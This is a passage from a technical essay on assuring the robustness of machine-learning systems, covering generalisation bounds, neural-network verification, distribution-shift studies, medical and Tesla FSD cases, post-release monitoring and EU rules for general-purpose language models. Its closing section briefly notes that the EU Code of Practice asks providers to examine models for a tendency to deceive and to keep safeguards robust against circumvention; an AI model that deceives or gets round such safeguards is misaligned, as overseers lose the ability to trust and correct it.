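where n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per sign and ρ the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sign. With 5,800 frames of 100 signs and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 197. The signs may not be independent either, if the testers photographed them all on one wet afternoon. It's safer to count signs than frames, and safer still to count journeys on different days.

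Independent tests support a claim only about the conditions the testers sampled. If they photograph 2,995 signs at random on motorways in June and the model makes no mistakes, they can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on those motorways in June. Another 10,000 photographs from the same source would support a stricter limit on the failure rate there, but they wouldn't support any claim about November.

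### Bounds on the error

The simplest kind of generalisation bound, which EASA suggests for large models, uses held-out data. If testers measure a model's error on n independent samples, the measured and expected errors differ by at most ε with probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the testers need n = 18,445 samples. If the model gets 3% of those samples wrong, they can claim with 95% confidence that its expected error lies between 2% and 4%. Halving ε to 0.005 takes four times as many samples.

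The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so it applies equally to a network with a thousand parameters or a billion. However, the developers must finalise the model before anyone uses the held-out data. If they test 20 candidates and choose the best, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(40/δ), and n rises to 33,424. This is a fairly small increase, but the correction doesn't work if the developers keep changing the model in response to the results. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, likewise warn that evaluating several models on the test set may invalidate the guarantee unless developers control the process.

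Bounds calculated from training data would avoid the need for a large held-out set. Classical bounds depend on the capacity of a family of models, as in the VC-dimension formula from EASA's concept paper, by which a modest network would need about 12 billion examples. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and developers usually train it on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. At that ratio, the classical bounds allow a gap of more than 100 percentage points between training error and error on new data. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it rules out nothing.

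Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, gave CIFAR-10 pictures random labels and found that standard networks could still fit every one of them. Such a network has no training error but is wrong on about 90% of new pictures. A bound on the gap between these two error rates that depends only on the type of network must therefore allow a gap this large even when the labels are correct, however carefully the bound is calculated.

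Newer bounds, called PAC-Bayes bounds, also depend on what the network learned. The developer chooses a probability distribution P over networks before using the data, and training produces another distribution Q, for example by adding small random changes to the trained weights. With probability of at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 5%, a KL of 5,000 allows a gap of about 22 percentage points, and a KL of 500 allows about 7. A network with millions of parameters can have a small KL if training changed it only slightly.

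Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this approach in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*. For networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, they guaranteed error rates no higher than about 16% to 22%, while the error rates on test data were around 3%. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) guaranteed an error rate of at most 96.5% for a network choosing among 1,000 classes. Guessing would give 99.9%, so this bound, although non-vacuous, is no help to an engineer.

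In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues lowered the guaranteed error bound for CIFAR-10 to about 17%, partly by using some of the data to choose P. These guarantees apply to networks drawn at random from Q, whereas a manufacturer usually installs one fixed network. Testing that network on 10,000 held-out pictures would estimate its error to within 1.4 percentage points. The held-out bound is therefore the better choice for an assessor unless data is very scarce.

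### What the European aviation studies concluded

Between 2019 and 2021, EASA ran two projects called CoDANN with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. The first examined generalisation, using landing guidance from camera images as its example. In slides about that project, EASA calls a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of its approach to assuring learned models.

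The second project examined what happens to such a guarantee outside the laboratory, using a camera system that looks for other aircraft. According to Cima and colleagues, the guarantee requires the inputs in use to fit the distribution identified during development. Someone therefore has to monitor the inputs, and the guarantee depends on how well they do it. Cima and colleagues also want evidence that the guarantee still holds on the aircraft's hardware and software.

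Besides its work on data, the MLEAP project had separate tasks on generalisation and robustness. EASA's *MLEAP* summary lists misunderstanding of generalisation bounds among the significant pitfalls in industrial practice. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who chose the network with the best value could get one that generalises worse. The summary also lists badly chosen data splits and evaluation metrics, which can spoil a held-out test too.

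The contractors distinguish robustness to pixel disturbances from robustness to changes in objects, whole scenes and driving or flying scenarios. One of their applications, the drone collision-avoidance system, can avoid part of the sampling problem because its network has to reproduce a finite table of manoeuvres. In principle, a developer can check every entry, and only the inputs between entries need another kind of evidence.

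The problem is also still unsolved in the United States. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in models and for new certification standards specific to AI.

### Proving that small changes do no harm

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a set. For image models, the property is usually local stability under changes of at most ε to any colour value. No tester could try every image within that limit, because even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture had only three possible values, there would be more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ images. A verification program instead calculates the range of values that each part of the network can produce.

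Take a tiny network with inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, each of which may change by up to 0.1. ReLU is a common function in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
m = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

where m is the score of the correct class minus the score of its rival. The network's answer is stable if m stays positive.

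The simplest method calculates a range for each value in a layer from the ranges in the layer before. Here x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and h₂ between 0.6 and 1.0. The lowest m these ranges allow is 2 × 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the proof fails.

But that combination can't occur, because h₁ = 0.2 requires the lowest x₁ and h₂ = 1.0 requires the highest. A better method tracks how each value depends on the inputs. Both sums are always positive here, so ReLU doesn't change them and m = x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.1, which proves that the answer is stable.

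In a real network, many of the sums can be either positive or negative. The program then encloses the bent ReLU function between two straight lines, which makes the final range wider than necessary. If the range is too wide to settle the question, the program splits the problem into two cases, one where the sum is positive and one where it's negative, and tries again. Thirty splits can produce over a billion cases, so the program often runs out of time on large networks.

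### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the stated property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples (inputs that break the property) in 1,182.

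| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

VGGNet16's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that a tool can prove it robust in any practical sense. Its 18 problems start with changes to a single pixel. The competition's object detector is also simplified and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition frame from the stop-sign camera contains more than 700 times as many numbers. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these methods did not scale to the networks in many industrial products, and the competition gives little reason to doubt this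 for large camera images.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose accuracy. One set of problems came from networks trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verification program also proves local stability.

| Pictures and limit on the change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Proof attempts that ran out of time |
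| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

By comparison, the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench had 93.6% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.3% accuracy under attack at 8/255. A better attack could lower the 75.3% but not the 35.5%, as long as the proofs are correct. A developer who needs a proof at that limit currently has to accept a much weaker classifier. That would be a poor choice for most road and medical products, because ordinary errors will be far more common than attacks.

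Verification programs can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool that came fourth in the competition, and one for the winner. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or vanish depending on the software. An assessor should ask for evidence that the tool is reliable and that the network it analysed matches the one in the product. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

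### Proof in fog

DeepCert, the method Paterson and colleagues use in the stop-sign example, uses a mathematical model of a real disturbance in place of limits such as 8/255, which don't correspond to anything a driver would recognise. The team connects a model of fog to the network and verifies that no fog level below some ε changes the classification of any sample in the verification set. They then plot the detector's mean average precision against ε.

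In their plot, which they label illustrative, the detector fails to meet the required 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. If fog never exceeds that level in normal operation, the team can argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement for fog. This method deals with classification, so verifying the detector's bounding boxes would require another method.

Suppose the fog model blends each colour value with white, making the new value (1 − ε) times the old one plus ε times 255. At ε = 0.5, a value of 100 becomes about 178, a change almost ten times as large as 8/255. The program can handle this because a single number, ε, controls all the pixels.

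The team still has to relate ε to real fog. One standard definition of visibility is the distance over which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. If ε is the share of light lost between the sign and the camera, then for a sign 80 metres away, ε = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, ε would be about 0.91. A detector proven only up to ε = 0.5 would therefore not meet a requirement for visibility between 100 and 200 metres at that distance.

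Real fog also thickens with distance and scatters headlamp light, and uniform blending leaves out both effects. The proof covers only the pictures the formula produces, so the team needs photographs of real fog to show that the formula is close enough.

### Why proofs around samples do not cover the ODD

DeepCert's guarantee applies only to the samples in the verification set, so a sign outside the set has no guarantee at any level of fog. Proofs of ordinary local stability have the same limit. If a program proves stability for 66% of 10,000 test pictures, the figure for new pictures is still a statistical estimate, and it still requires independent samples from the right source.

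The proven regions also do not join up to cover the ODD. The edge of a sign moves across the picture between one video frame and the next, changing some pixels from red to white. Those pixels change by far more than 8/255, so even the next frame of the same sign usually falls outside the proven region.

The regions can be very small when the disturbance is realistic. In MetaRoom, a set of VNN-COMP problems about indoor scenes, each problem covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that scale, covering the last 80 metres before one stop sign would take about four million proofs, even for a car driving in a perfectly straight line in constant light.

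Local stability also doesn't show that a network's answer is right. One traffic-sign network in the competition was 96% accurate on German signs but 82% on Chinese signs of the same classes. Proofs of local stability around German test images would not have revealed the difference.

A proof can cover much more when the inputs are few and the rule is easy to state. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and their properties apply to whole regions of possible encounters. Another set of problems in the competition, cersyve, requires a proof over the entire bounded range of states for controllers with two to six inputs. An engineer can write down what such a controller must do, but nobody has a formula for which pixel values make up a stop sign. An assessor can therefore reasonably ask about proof over the whole declared range for a system like the altitude adviser. For a camera model,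 proof is a useful addition to testing where the hazard analysis includes small disturbances or tampering, but most of the evidence still has to come from tests on sampled images.

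## Whether test results hold in new conditions and in use

Tests on sampled images support a claim only about the source of those images. Collecting a second set of images and running the same models on it is a direct way to find out how much this limit matters.

### The same test, built twice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two of the most widely used image benchmarks. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals, gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions, and drew 10,000 pictures from those that passed. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the larger collection the originals came from. They then tested models published over a decade on both the old and new sets.

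| Model | Original test set | New test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, a method without deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, which Recht and colleagues concluded were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models got almost exactly their original ImageNet scores. Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by only about one point. The newest models generally lost the least, but they should have lost the most if the drop came from researchers tuning models to the old test sets over years of reuse.

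*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) gives a likely reason for the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set. Recht and colleagues had matched the new set to the original by how often workers agreed that a picture showed its label. Because only a few workers saw each picture, some unclear pictures scored well by luck, and more of these entered the new set. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

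The models had therefore not failed as badly as the first figures suggest, but an assessor still has a problem. Recht and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 results with the formula

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

A model with 95% accuracy on the old test set would score about 88% on the new one. If the requirement were 95%, the model would pass on the old set and fail on the new one, even though the teams that collected the pictures followed the same instructions. The requirement should therefore specify how testers choose pictures and how they handle those that people find hard to label.

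### Natural changes

A rebuilt test set is about the mildest distribution shift on which a model can be tested. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise and adversarial changes, and others were natural, such as new photographs, neighbouring video frames and household objects at odd angles.

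Taori and colleagues counted a model as more robust only if it scored higher under a shift than its ordinary accuracy predicted. Fang and colleagues later used the same measure for CLIP. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, a model with 76% ordinary accuracy should score about 64%. If a model has those same two scores after training on noise, the training has not made it more robust to this shift, even if it now copes well with noise.

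Most methods that helped with artificial changes helped little or not at all with natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, and it closed only part of the gap. This weakens any safety case that relies on ImageNet-C scores alone.

Artificial alterations can still be useful. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues found that some augmentation methods helped with real blurred photographs, but not with changes of geography. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding about similarity, since blurring a photograph of a street in one country doesn't make it look like a street in another.

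WILDS, published by Koh and colleagues in 2021, is a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. One of them, Camelyon17, contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which the model must classify by whether they show tumour. Models trained on images from three of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of held-out images from those hospitals, but only 70.3% from a hospital they had not seen. Accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across ten random seeds, so the variation between seeds found on ImageNet-C also occurs in real medical data.

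Koh and colleagues separated the effect of shift from the difficulty of the test images by comparing two models on satellite images from later years. A model trained only on older images had 32.3% accuracy in its worst region of the world. A model whose training data included some later images reached 48.6% on the same test. The later images were hard for both models, but the change in time accounted for about 16 percentage points of the first model's errors. As in DomainBed, the special training methods did not consistently beat ordinary training.

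### Accuracy on the line

Testing in every new hospital or city is expensive, so it would help if accuracy on familiar data could predict accuracy there. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that it often can. They trained a wide variety of models on one dataset, measured each model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data, and plotted the two figures against each other. The study included more than 3,000 models, and on many datasets the points lay close to a straight line.

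The line appears most clearly after a conversion called the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose earlier models fit the line

converted new accuracy = 0.9 × converted familiar accuracy − 0.4

A model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data then has a converted value of 2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4 on the new data, which is 91.9% accuracy. A model with 84.1% gets 0.5, or 69.1%. Accuracy falls in both cases, but the line makes the loss predictable.

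Miller and colleagues measure how well a line fits by R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains. R² was 0.984 for satellite images from later years and 0.990 for artificial fog on CIFAR-10 pictures. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. A team that doubled its clear-weather images could therefore expect somewhat better results in this artificial fog, but a large gap would remain.

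The fit was much looser for wildlife photographs from new cameras. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line (R² = 0.881), and models trained from scratch followed another (R² = 0.536). An assessor who used the wrong line would get the wrong prediction, and the second line fits too loosely to be much use for a safety claim.

Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracy on tumour images from familiar hospitals did not predict their accuracy on images from a new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it but did not eliminate it.

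### When better scores mean worse results

The relation can even reverse. In the cow photographs described at the start, judging by the grass gives the right answer 95% of the time, and judging by the animal 94%. When the backgrounds are reversed, judging by the grass is right only 5% of the time, while judging by the animal is still right 94% of the time. A model that relied on grass for half of its answers would be right on 94.5% of familiar pictures and 49.5% of reversed ones. Relying on grass more would slightly raise the first figure and sharply lower the second.

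In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues showed that this also happens with real data. They argue that earlier studies missed it because of the models they had chosen. If every team trains in the ordinary way, nearly all the models may rely on the shortcut to a similar degree, and a plot of their scores can't show what happens when that reliance changes. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), Sanyal and colleagues found that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can also break the relation.

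In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test set can measure a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Accuracy on familiar data should then not be a good predictor of accuracy on the test set. A strong linear relationship between the two may therefore mean that the benchmark never tested for reliance on the shortcut.

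The other study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched popular benchmarks for groups of shifted images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse. It found such groups in many of the benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted images. This shows that an overall trend line can hide the problem. But because the researchers searched for images with this pattern, engineers can't use the size of a group to estimate how often the problem will occur on the road.

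Suppose a shortcut from familiar data gives the right answer on 800 of 1,000 images from a new city and the wrong answer on the other 200. Model A is right on 90% of the 800 and 70% of the 200, or 86% overall. Model B is right on 96% and 50%, or 86.8% overall. If B also scored higher on familiar data, overall accuracy in the new city would rise with accuracy on familiar data, even though B is 20 percentage points worse on the images that contradict the shortcut.

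An assessor can use a line that predicts performance in a new condition from the original test score to decide which candidate models deserve an expensive field test. The line must have been fitted on labelled data from the same new condition, using models trained in a similar way, and it must fit within each important subset of the data. But a team with this labelled data can test the finished model on it directly, so the line saves work mainly for later versions. It also can't reliably rank models whose scores are close. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, the model that had originally come first fell to third place because the leading scores were so close.

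A model far below the line is more informative, because its performance has dropped more in the new condition than that of comparable models. The team should check whether it relies on a shortcut before doing anything else with it.

### Hospitals

Medicine offers the most evidence from practice, because outside researchers can test a finished model on data from their own patients. In a 2022 review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for reading medical images, Yu and colleagues found that 81% did worse on outside data than on the developers' own. About a quarter lost at least 0.10 on the performance scale.

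That scale is usually the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

The pneumonia model that recognised hospitals by their metal tokens comes from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three sources. They trained a network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-back X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled X-rays.

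Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training sources. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the internal score rose but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is unusually direct evidence that requiring equal disease rates across data sources can affect generalisation.

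Testing at an outside hospital would have exposed the fault, but a requirement to calculate the AUC separately for each training hospital would have been easier to meet and would have caught much of it. Recognising the hospital cannot raise these AUCs, because each one compares only patients from the same hospital. In this case the developers were the researchers and the model was not a product, so it is known what they tested.

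In a more extreme case, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the approach of published systems whose images of infected and uninfected patients came largely from different collections. The AUC was about 0.99 on held-back images from the same collections but fell to the 0.70s on images from other hospitals. The networks had relied partly on text markers at the edge of the film and on how patients held their shoulders. A data requirement that every source include images of both infected and uninfected patients would have revealed the problem before training.

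Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when Wong and colleagues checked it in 2021. At Michigan's university hospital, 2,552 of 38,455 stays involved sepsis. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, of which about one in eight involved sepsis. It caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%.

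Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient records from three health systems, but the full results of its tests are not public. The company objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals do before switching the model on. The objection answers only part of the criticism, because tuning the alarm threshold changes the number of alarms but can't change the AUC. A better defence is that the study and Epic may have defined sepsis differently.

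A model's measured performance also depends on when its predictions are made. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues tested the model on more than 77,000 hospital stays and got an AUC of 0.62 when they counted predictions made until the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the problem. Much of the model's predictive ability seems to have come from signs that doctors were already acting.

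It would have helped to require that only predictions made before treatment be counted, and that the model run silently at each new hospital before staff see its alarms. With 100 sepsis cases, a hospital could measure the share the model caught to within about nine percentage points, easily enough to notice a figure of 33%. At the rate Michigan saw sepsis cases, collecting 100 would have taken less than two weeks.

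### Cars in glare, fog and dust

Outsiders can't easily test a carmaker's software on a new set of roads, so the evidence about cars comes mostly from crashes. The most relevant case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software that detects when the cameras can't see properly and warns the driver.

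In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage on 18 March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, in each of which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

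Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, the stage before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will consider six more crashes. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as still under way. The article also reports that a Tesla hit a parked police car in California that month, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed.

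NHTSA's questions to Tesla are much like the data and testing requirements discussed earlier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training, validation and test data for the warning software contained. It asks for the software's correct detections, false alarms and misses, and its warning threshold. It also asks what Tesla validated in poor visibility before and after it stopped using radar, and what trade-offs it made when it reduced false braking.

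Tesla had until 12 August to reply, and its answers are not public, so outsiders don't know what the company had tested. Tesla evidently knew something about the limits of cameras. In the first stage, it gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits.

A requirement for each visibility condition would have exposed late warnings before release. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 62.5 metres before braking and about 52 while braking, so the alert has to come when the car is at least 115 metres from the vehicle. The requirement could say that in low sun, fog or dust the system shall either detect a stationary vehicle at 115 metres or have warned the driver by then. Testers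 could check this on a closed track with an artificial target.

The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions a system is designed to operate in, is also part of the problem. NHTSA lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including his claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they match the system's capabilities. If Tesla's safety engineers used that claim as the ODD, they would have to verify the system in thick fog. If they used a narrower ODD, the system would need to recognise reliably when it had left that domain.

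Nine crashes don't establish a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far its cars drive in such conditions. The letter asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather, so even a complete answer to that question would leave the rate unknown. Tesla may also be unable to report every crash. NHTSA says limits in the company's data and labelling prevented uniform identification of such crashes, and believes this could have led to under-reporting.

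### Watching the inputs after release

Monitoring has to be planned at the design stage, since a manufacturer that doesn't record weather, software version and outcome can't reconstruct them later. The usual method compares incoming data with training data. The team chooses some measurements, such as brightness, contrast or the model's output scores, records their distribution in the training data, and raises an alarm if recent inputs differ by more than chance would explain. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser et al., 2019) compared several ways of doing this for images and found that statistical tests on the outputs of a trained classifier worked best overall.

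Suppose a hospital reads 100 scans a day. The team scales a brightness measurement to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. The average of 100 independent scans then has a standard deviation of 0.1. Later, a new scanner shifts the true average to 0.25. The team has to decide how far the daily average may move before the monitor raises an alarm.

| Alarm if the average moves by more than | False alarms | Chance of noticing the scanner |
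| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, checked daily | About 17 a year | 69% on the first day |
| 0.3, checked daily | About one a year | 31% on the first day |
| 0.4, checked daily | One in about 43 years | 7% on the first day |
| 0.113, checked weekly on 700 scans | One in about seven years | Over 99.9% in the first full week |

With a limit of 0.3, the team would notice the scanner after about three days on average, and with 0.4 after about fifteen. Weekly checks give few false alarms and would almost certainly detect the scanner, but the model may misread a week of scans first. A short disturbance, such as one afternoon with a faulty lamp, might not show up in the weekly average. The right choice depends on how much harm the model could do while the team waits.

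Adding more measurements also has a drawback, because it causes more false alarms. If the team monitors 50 independent measurements at the three-standard-deviation limit, it will get a false alarm on about 46 days a year instead of one. It can raise the limits to compensate, but then each real shift takes longer to detect.

Even a real shift may do no harm. If the pneumonia model ignores brightness, a scanner that produces brighter images won't change its answers. If a clinic starts to see more patients whose disease is obvious, accuracy may rise. Comparing inputs also can't detect concept shift, such as a new threshold for diagnosing diabetes, so the team needs labels to detect it.

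After an alarm, the team should therefore label a random sample of recent inputs and measure the errors. Suppose the model was 95% accurate at release and the team labels 100 new scans. If it treats ten or more errors as a real decline, it will be wrong about 3% of the time when accuracy is still 95%, and will detect a fall to 85% about 94% of the time. This sample could easily miss a fall to 92%, so a stricter requirement needs more labelled scans.

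Cars can produce some labels themselves. A camera that misses a vehicle at 115 metres usually detects it at 30 metres, so the software can then mark the earlier frames in the recording as misses. Hospitals may wait days or weeks for the diagnosis needed to label a case, and the model's own alarms can distort the labels. If a sepsis alarm leads to early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a useful alarm may look false in the record.

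The model's alarm rate is an early signal that needs no labels. Wong and colleagues counted the Epic model's alerts at 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Total alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. The count could not show whether there was more sepsis or the model was mistaking COVID-19 for it, but it gave staff good reason to check. The Michigan hospital turned the model off that April.

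### When to retrain and verify again

Retraining takes time, so the system needs a safe response until it is retrained. Under the Safety Critical Systems Club's objective ARC1-2, the system should tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with the training inputs. For example, a car might slow down and hand control to the driver with enough notice, and a hospital might send the affected scans to a radiologist.

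Some events should lead to renewed verification even if every monitor is quiet.

| Event | Retrain? | Verify again? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled samples show that a slice has fallen below its requirement | Yes, unless the cause is a fault such as a dirty lens | Yes |
| Inputs have shifted but labelled samples show no decline | No | Only if the inputs now lie outside the range already verified |
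| The manufacturer changes or removes a sensor | Only if tests with the new hardware fail | Yes, before release |
| The correct label for some inputs changes | Yes, after correcting the old labels | Yes, with corrected test data |
| The manufacturer extends the ODD | If the data lacks the new conditions | Yes, against new requirements |
| A crash or near miss reveals a failure that engineers can reproduce | Usually | Yes, including the assumptions behind the requirement |

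Tesla's removal of radar belongs in the third row. The camera model may work exactly as before, but the system has lost a sensor that could detect objects through fog, so the camera's permitted failure rate in fog has to be recalculated from the hazard.

The team has to verify the model again on every slice, as it does after last-layer retraining. It also needs to test the model on new failures that were left out of training. If the team has collected 300 foggy signs that the detector missed, it might train on the signs from 200 journeys and keep those from another 50 journeys for people outside the development team to test with.

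The manufacturer should set the alarm limits and the table of responses before release, as the FDA's change control plans already allow for medical device updates. Once an alarm sounds, raising the limit will be much cheaper than withdrawing the product.

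## Robustness requirements for general-purpose language models

A manufacturer can set alarm limits for a sign detector because the detector does one task on a stated range of roads. A single general-purpose language model, such as one behind ChatGPT or Claude, may draft a letter, advise a patient and spend hours changing a company's software, and customers keep finding new uses for it. Its developer therefore can't write a complete operational design domain (ODD) for it, let alone test every slice.

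No one can read all the training data either. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples and train it further by reinforcement learning (RL), where a program or another model scores its attempts at a task. A model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, might train on 260 billion tokens. Reading them at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 1,500 years.

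The property that must stay robust is often different too. A photograph of a stop sign has one correct label, but a language model told to tidy up a folder can do so acceptably in many ways, and whether it was wrong to delete a file depends on what the user allowed. Developers want the model to follow instructions, stay within its authority and report honestly what it did, and somebody has to judge this conduct case by case.

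### What rules and developers require now

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and adds extra ones for the most advanced, which it describes as posing systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four extra duties in Article 55(1): evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

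The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. The chapter's chairs call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Unlike a harmonised standard, it gives no legal presumption of conformity (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice*, 2025).

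Providers that sign the Code agree to examine a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, as well as its capabilities. Their safeguards must be sufficiently robust against attempts to get round them. The Code doesn't quantify "sufficiently", so the word has the same weakness as "appropriate" in the rules for high-risk systems. Each provider must also decide for itself, in advance, what level of risk it will accept, and defend that level to the EU's AI Office.

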